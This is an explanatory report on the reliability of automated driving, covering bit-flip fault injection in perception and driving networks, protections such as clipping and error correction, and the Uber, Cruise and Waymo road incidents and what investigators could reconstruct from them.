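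This example is a fault in an activation, a temporary result that the next image overwrites. A fault in a weight lasts until the software reloads the network, even if a single neutron caused it. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at every position, so one flip can corrupt a whole feature map. Geissler and colleagues found that, with ten flips in the sign and exponent bits, the networks misclassified at least half of the images when the flips were in weights and about a third or more when they were in activations.

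On traffic camera pictures, weight faults most often made the network output "car", while activation faults most often made it output "background". Missing a road user is usually worse for a driving system than mistaking it for a car.

### Random flips in a whole driving system

These experiments tested single networks, but Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used DriveFI to inject faults into two complete systems designed for Level 4. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove on three simulated freeways, and Baidu's Apollo in three simulated city scenarios.

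The researchers first flipped random bits in the results of instructions on the graphics chip that ran DriveAV. In 2,400 runs, 1.9 per cent of the flips altered a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang. The simulated car never came dangerously close to another vehicle or left its lane. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.125 per cent of such flips could still be dangerous.

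Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this resilience. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong command usually lasts only a moment. It also combines several sensors, tracks objects over time and smooths its commands. On most stretches of road, the car also has room to recover. An error therefore has to occur in the wrong place at the wrong moment to be dangerous, and random injection seldom produces that combination.

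### How DriveFI searches for the wrong moment

DriveFI measures the car's safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe if δ is above zero both ahead and to the side, where the lane boundaries count as objects. A fault is critical if the car is safe without it and DriveFI predicts that δ will fall to zero or below with it. The search for critical faults works as follows:

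1. Run a scenario without faults and record the software's variables in every scene, meaning at every camera image.
2. Choose a scene and set one variable to a false value, such as full throttle or "no obstacle".
3. Predict the car's speed and direction one step later.
4. Calculate the new margin, and keep the fault if it is critical.
5. Inject the critical faults in the simulator, one at a time.

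The prediction in the third step comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule that gives its likely values based on the variables that point to it. In DriveFI the arrows follow the flow of data, for example from the detected objects to the planner's throttle command, then to the smoothed command and the car's next speed. Jha and colleagues fitted the rules to simulated runs with and without random faults.

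To predict the effect of a false throttle value, DriveFI fixes the throttle at that value and removes the arrows leading into it, because the planner no longer determines it. Variables that do not depend on the throttle keep their recorded values. The prediction takes far less time than a simulation.

Suppose a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s and the fitted rule adds 1 m/s times the throttle to its speed in the next step. With a throttle of 0.2, the next speed is 33.7 m/s. On a straight road with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.7² / (2 × 6), or 94.6 metres, to stop. If a fault raises the throttle to 0.6, the next speed is 34.1 m/s and the car needs 96.9 metres.

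| Scene | d_safe | δ, throttle 0.2 | δ, throttle 0.6 | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 115 m | 20.4 m | 18.1 m | No |
| A van has just cut in | 96 m | 1.4 m | −0.9 m | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they resemble a case in the study. A vehicle changed lanes in front of the car and cut its margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed.

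### The 561 critical faults

DriveFI searched the three Apollo scenarios, each with 2,400 scenes. With 41 types of fault, there were 98,400 possible faults per scenario, or 295,200 in all. DriveFI found 561 critical faults in under four hours, whereas simulating every fault in a single scenario would have taken 615 days. Simulating the 561 faults afterwards required about another 54 hours.

In those simulations, 460 of the faults, or 82 per cent, led to a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an object ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. In 95 per cent of the hazards, the car hit a pedestrian. The throttle was the most common target, with 24 per cent of the critical faults. Next were the input to the controller that smooths the commands and the type of obstacle reported after the software combines the sensor data.

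The critical faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In these scenes, the software was typically registering a pedestrian for the first time, or the car was starting to brake or taking a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. One scenario had no critical scenes because all the other traffic was in another lane. A list of critical scenes is useful even if the injected faults are unrealistic, because a late detection or a planning mistake would probably be dangerous at the same moments.

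The comparison with random injection is less clear. Jha and colleagues ran about 5,000 random experiments over several weeks without finding a hazard. Random draws from the same 295,200 faults should have hit about eight of the 460 dangerous ones. The random experiments, however, seem to include the 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV, which is different software on different roads. Part of DriveFI's advantage may therefore come from more harmful faults as well as better timing.

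More importantly, DriveFI created the 561 faults by changing named variables in Apollo's program, mostly to their highest or lowest values, on the assumption that a hardware error could have the same effect. A software conflict prevented the team from flipping bits in the graphics chips that ran Apollo. The study therefore shows that a sudden full-throttle command can kill a pedestrian, but not how often a neutron or a worn-out chip would cause such a command. The team also assumed that error correction protected the main memory, so they did not test lasting faults in the weights.

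### Protection in memory and by duplication

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5 per cent more memory. Each bit affects a different combination of checks, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the bit that flipped. The usual version corrects one flip in each group of 64 and detects two, but may miss three or more.

Error correction in memory does not protect the calculations themselves. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes Google AI processors running under a proton beam. Some results were wrong even though the main memory reported no uncorrectable error, and the researchers concluded that most silent errors arose in the processor's logic and on-chip memory.

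A carmaker can catch errors in calculation by running everything twice and comparing the results. Tung and colleagues say that detection takes twice the computing and correction takes three times, because two differing results don't show which one is right. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) reports that Tesla's driving computer used duplication. But if both copies read the same corrupted weight from a shared memory, they will produce the same wrong result and the comparison will miss the error.

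Checksums take less computation to check the large multiplications in a network, but they can miss some errors. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), an existing checksum method detected every single-bit flip and every burst of flips in 20 trials of each, but none of ten multi-bit errors confined to one row of the result.

### Clipping activations to their normal range

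A third kind of protection looks for the extremely large numbers that the worst flips produce. The maker runs the network on many training images, records the largest activation in each layer, and adds a check that intervenes when a value exceeds that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. A method called Ranger would replace the result with 10, while another called Clipper would replace it with 0, which in this case is much closer to the original value.

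Clipping works well against single flips and adds little computation. *Ranger* (2020) reports that clipping cut the share of flips that silently corrupted the output from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent in image classifiers, with about 0.53 per cent more computation. In steering networks the share fell from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent, so about one harmful flip in ten still got through. Geissler and colleagues compared several methods and found that Clipper reduced wrong answers from weight faults by a factor of more than 50.

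The method can detect only values outside the normal range. If the limit is 10, a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 9 passes the check. The method also does little for 8-bit weights, which cannot become huge. NaN can get through too, because the computer treats "NaN is greater than 10" as false, so the software needs a separate check for it. A limit set too low would cut off the correct response to an unusual scene, although Geissler and colleagues saw no such cases in their tests.

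Permanent defects may produce a different mix of errors. Tung and colleagues used more than three million hours of simulation to study stuck wires in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre chip. About half of the corrupted values were zero, and only 1 per cent were infinity or NaN. Of the remaining corruptions, fewer than 40 per cent had a single flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often.

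Zero is within the normal range of nearly every layer, so clipping would miss about half of these corruptions. A single false zero rarely matters, but faults in the circuits that schedule the chip's work often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processing block's output. In a car, that might erase a large part of what the network had detected in an image. The study did not use an automotive chip, so the exact percentages may not apply, but it gives good reason to doubt safety arguments that consider only single bit flips.

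### Newer networks

Many recent perception networks are transformers, in which every part of an image can influence every other part, so an error has more ways to spread. When researchers flipped weight bits in DINO-DETR, a transformer that detects objects, its detection score on the KITTI driving images fell from 86.9 to 81.6. *Global Clipper* (2024) reports that clipping adapted to transformers restored the full score and that older clipping methods did worse. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that larger transformers were more vulnerable than smaller ones, but its experiments excluded flips of the top exponent bit, which was the most dangerous bit in the earlier tests.

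Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested bit flips in the weights of openpilot's driving network, with openpilot driving in closed loop in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path, tried flipping individual bits in the top 100, and kept the two flips that moved the path furthest in a chosen direction. They activated these flips either at a random time or when the car was close to the vehicle ahead or the edge of its lane.

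| Flipped bits | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Two at random | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Two from the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Two from the search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Unlike in DriveFI, the timing of the flips made only a modest difference, plausibly because a corrupted weight persists and the car soon reaches a scene where it matters. When the flips made the car steer right, it reached a hazardous state after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves a Level 2 driver very little time. The search also worked on a newer openpilot version with a different design and 16-bit weights, where 27.5 per cent of runs ended in a forward collision.

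Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because ordinary error correction cannot repair two flips in one group of bits. But it does detect them, and a car could then reload the network. If the two bits are in different groups, the memory would correct both. The results therefore apply mainly to memory without error correction, or to systems that don't act on the errors it detects. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so an accidental flip of one particular pair is extremely unlikely.

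*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same contrast between chosen and random flips. Three chosen flips reduced a simulated robot's success rate from 88 per cent to zero, while 300 random flips did no harm. Chosen flips are a realistic danger if an attacker can alter the memory, but they cannot be used to estimate the risk from radiation.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on a small NVIDIA computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulated road. They flipped bits in the calculations of a staged system with a learned planner. Faults in the control stage caused the most failures and faults in perception the fewest, much as DriveFI had found with throttle commands. They did not flip bits in their end-to-end system, a version of PilotNet, so the ranking may not apply to designs without separate stages.

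Real hardware can also deliver a correct result too late. When the staged system lost 1 per cent of its camera images, it completed 97 per cent of overtaking manoeuvres. When it lost 10 per cent of the images, it completed only 55 per cent of the manoeuvres, although it still followed another vehicle successfully in 94 per cent of runs. A test that only changes numbers in a program would miss this kind of failure.

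### What an assessor can take from an injection test

An injection test can show that an error is dangerous, or that a protection catches it. To estimate risk, the assessor also needs to know how often the error occurs and how long it lasts. Suppose a bit flips once every 46,000 hours, 1.9 per cent of flips change a command, as in DriveAV, and 68 of every 7,200 scenes are critical, as in Apollo. Multiplying the flip rate by those two fractions gives about four dangerous errors per billion hours.

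If the flip is in a weight and stays there until the next restart, the car may well reach a critical scene with the error still present. The last factor is then close to 1, which gives about 400 per billion hours. For comparison, the EU's indicative criterion is 100 deaths per billion hours from all causes. Neither result is an estimate for a real car, because not every dangerous error kills somebody and the three factors come from different chips and programs. The hundredfold difference between the results comes entirely from the assumption about how long the error lasts, and a maker can limit that time by checking the stored weights against a clean copy every few seconds.

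The assessor should therefore ask why the maker chose its fault model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) argues that faults injected at the software level do not spread realistically through a calculation. A good set of tests would include blocks of zeros and errors in several bits, and run the final, compressed network on the car's own chip. The simulator matters too, because a scene counts as critical only if the simulated pedestrian steps out at that moment.

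After retraining the network, the maker has to repeat the injection tests, among others, and measure the clipping limits again, since the old limits could let errors through or cut off correct values.

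## Uber, Cruise and Waymo: failures on public roads

Unlike the simulated crashes in DriveFI, the best-known failures of automated vehicles on American roads harmed or endangered real people. No hardware error has come to light in any of them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking down. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Since 2025 robotaxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and in 2026 one drove into floodwater. Investigators could explain the Uber crash almost completely, but much less is public about the Waymo failures.

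### Tempe, second by second

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 driven by an experimental automated system, with an operator on board to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at the speed limit of about 72 km/h when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

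The software used lidar, radar and cameras to detect an object and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

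| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switches between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
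| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about six metres sideways between when the software first detected her and when it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown that she was crossing. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Even when a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software still predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

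The one-second pause was also part of the design. It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had introduced it because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but the car gave no signal when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, it was too late for that, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, killing her at the scene.

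### What could still have prevented the crash

Nothing in the car had broken, and the system reported no sensor failure. The unstable classification was a functional insufficiency. Uber's engineers made it far more dangerous through their design, which discarded the earlier positions, made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and suppressed the braking. The operator and the company then failed to supervise a system with these limits.

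Judging roughly from the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the woman when the software first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's braking limits it could have stopped in about 42 metres, 26 while the braking built up and 16 at the full 7 m/s², so a correct prediction at that point would have let it stop in time.

When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres away. If it had braked at once under the same braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the faster braking build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The wrong prediction therefore mattered more than the pause, and the limit on how fast braking could build up mattered about as much as the pause.

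Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Sometimes slowing the car was enough to avoid her, because it gave her time to walk clear.

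After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts with Volvo's system. It also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it removed the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is good evidence that the changes dealt with this crash. But the engineers knew the scene when they made the changes, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

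### The operator and the company

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

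In a re-enactment at the same time of night, a police officer in the car could see a person with a bicycle from about 190 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber's share of the responsibility seems larger than this ranking suggests. People predictably become less vigilant when they supervise a system that usually works, as the studies of Tesla and Volvo drivers found, and this operator had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

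Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then removed the second, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the operator in the crash. Even so, managers caught 18 operators using phones against the rules between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests the problem was common.

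Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. Prosecutors had charged the operator with negligent homicide, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

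### Cruise: a frontal collision classed as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane (Carrier Management, 2024). The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. But its software classed its own collision with her as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three underlying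 errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was.

Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The UN rules allow a stop on the shoulder for similar reasons. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. A cautious rule would keep the car still whenever the software has lost track of a person who was just ahead.

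Cruise attributed the behaviour to its collision detection software and recalled 950 cars in November. NHTSA recorded that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

By then, Cruise had lost its permits for driverless cars, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended on 24 October. According to Cruise's account of the order, the DMV did this partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Luu, summarising a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that more than 100 employees already knew about it that morning. Staff had planned to disclose it by playing the full video. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024)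 reports that regulators received only part of the 45-second recording, which the company blamed on internet problems. Cruise's staff did not describe what the missing part showed.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and a month later GM stopped funding the robotaxis.

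Outsiders can follow the main chain of errors but cannot check all of it. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the published reviews, describes Exponent's 86-page analysis as redacted. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice it filed in December 2025 to recall 3,067 cars.

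The cars were designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

This resembles the retraining regressions described in the bug studies. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the release and caused this behaviour only after another part of the software gave it different predictions. A test of the prediction stage alone might have shown an improvement. It is unclear from the notice whether the change involved retraining a network, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

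Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that prioritises staying still for a school bus over making way for it. The recall notice mentions 12 police citations and no collisions.

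CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, at least four of them after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the explanation in the recall notice cannot account for them.

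The NTSB described one of the later Austin incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

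The software seems to have been uncertain whether the bus's signals were active, so the rule about priority vehicles may have played no part in this. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district met in December to review the collection of data on the buses' light patterns, which fits that explanation. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly, and it does not determine the probable cause.

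Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Human drivers far outnumber Waymo cars, so comparing the two requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that the total is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

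The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because NHTSA may have counted over a longer period afterwards. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 15 in the 27 school weeks after it, 60 per cent would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. But if the August release had been the only cause, the incidents should have stopped. NHTSA is now trying to find out what caused the later ones.

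### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

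In this case, perception worked but the response was functionally insufficient, because on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping. The recall covers 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone uncorrected for four years.

Waymo again left the field for the cause blank, so the reason for the response is not public. One possible reason is that most water on a fast road is shallow, and stopping for every puddle would endanger the traffic behind. The software would then have to estimate the water's depth, which is hard to do from the surface.

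Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Narrowing the operational design domain this way is quick and requires no retraining, but it depends on predicting where water will collect. The San Antonio case was the city's second recent one, according to Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, and Waymo also suspended service there. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

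A public recall notice may explain little about why a system failed. In another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo stated that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed. The possible reasons it gave were that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first is a planning problem and the second a perception problem, and they need different repairs.

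Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported that by late November the California DMV had banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and that the company issued a further recall because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gave the number of cars as 4,488 and described a second recall, for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

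### How far each cause could be reconstructed

| Failure | What the published record explains | Who supplied the explanation | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Each class, prediction and braking decision | NTSB, using Uber's data | What in the perception software made the classes change |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The wrong type of impact and the manoeuvre that followed | Exponent, hired by Cruise | The redacted parts of the analysis |
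| Waymo, school buses | Why the August release made cars drive on | Waymo | The causes of many later incidents |
| Waymo, flood | That the car detected the water and slowed | Waymo | Why it did not stop |

The Tempe crash is the best explained of these failures because the software logged intermediate results that people could read, and an independent investigator had access to them. The NTSB's account describes the changes in class between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but does not trace them to particular training data or weights. Uber did not need that explanation to make the system safer, since keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes helps regardless of the cause.

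Waymo's logs may be just as detailed, but outsiders mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Five days later Waymo said that the car had detected her as soon as she emerged from behind a parked vehicle and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also estimated, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. These claims may well be right, but to check them outsiders would need the sensor recordings and the reaction time the model assumed for the human driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash.

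### What an end-to-end network would leave to read

If a plain end-to-end network had driven the car in Tempe, its logs would have contained the sensor data, the planned path, and the brake and steering commands. Investigators would have seen that the path led straight towards the woman until about a second before impact. But they would have had no list of changing classifications and no predicted path for her, so they could not have told directly from the logs why the car planned that path.

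They could still experiment with the recording. If the car braked after they erased the bicycle, the combination of a person and a bicycle would be a likely cause of the failure. If it braked after they added a crosswalk, the network probably relied on road markings to recognise people crossing. To test whether the network used the woman's earlier movement, they could replay only the last half-second and see whether the path changed. But as with the car that braked before a bridge, they would first have to think of the right experiment, whereas Uber's logs showed the repeated changes of class directly.

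A repair would also be less certain in an end-to-end network, because its maker would have to retrain it. Uber could change the rule that discarded earlier positions and check the new rule directly.

Investigators could read an object list from a modular end-to-end system, or written reasons like Alpamayo's, but neither would prove what had determined the car's path. Some of the evidence might still be available with any design, because a maker could keep programmed rules for what a car does after a collision, and the software could log those as usual.

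Data recorders that record only the car's movements would help investigators very little. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the crash. Investigators with only this data could have established the car's speed and when the operator braked, but not that Uber's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The UN's technical regulation requires camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, and these would be much more useful. In Tempe, they would have covered the whole approach from the first detection, but not the operator's earlier glances, even if the requirement included the cabin camera. In San Francisco, they would have covered the dragging only if it had ended within seven seconds of the recorded event. Most of the school-bus violations involved no collision that could trigger a recording. In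 the January case, investigators also needed the messages between the car and the remote assistant.

To replay an event, investigators need the images, the exact version of the network, the calibration of the car's sensors and anything the network had stored from earlier images. The recorder may also compress the images in a way that changes the network's output. An authority can test for this before any crash by having the maker replay an ordinary drive from the recorder's data alone and comparing the resulting path with the one the car planned on the road.
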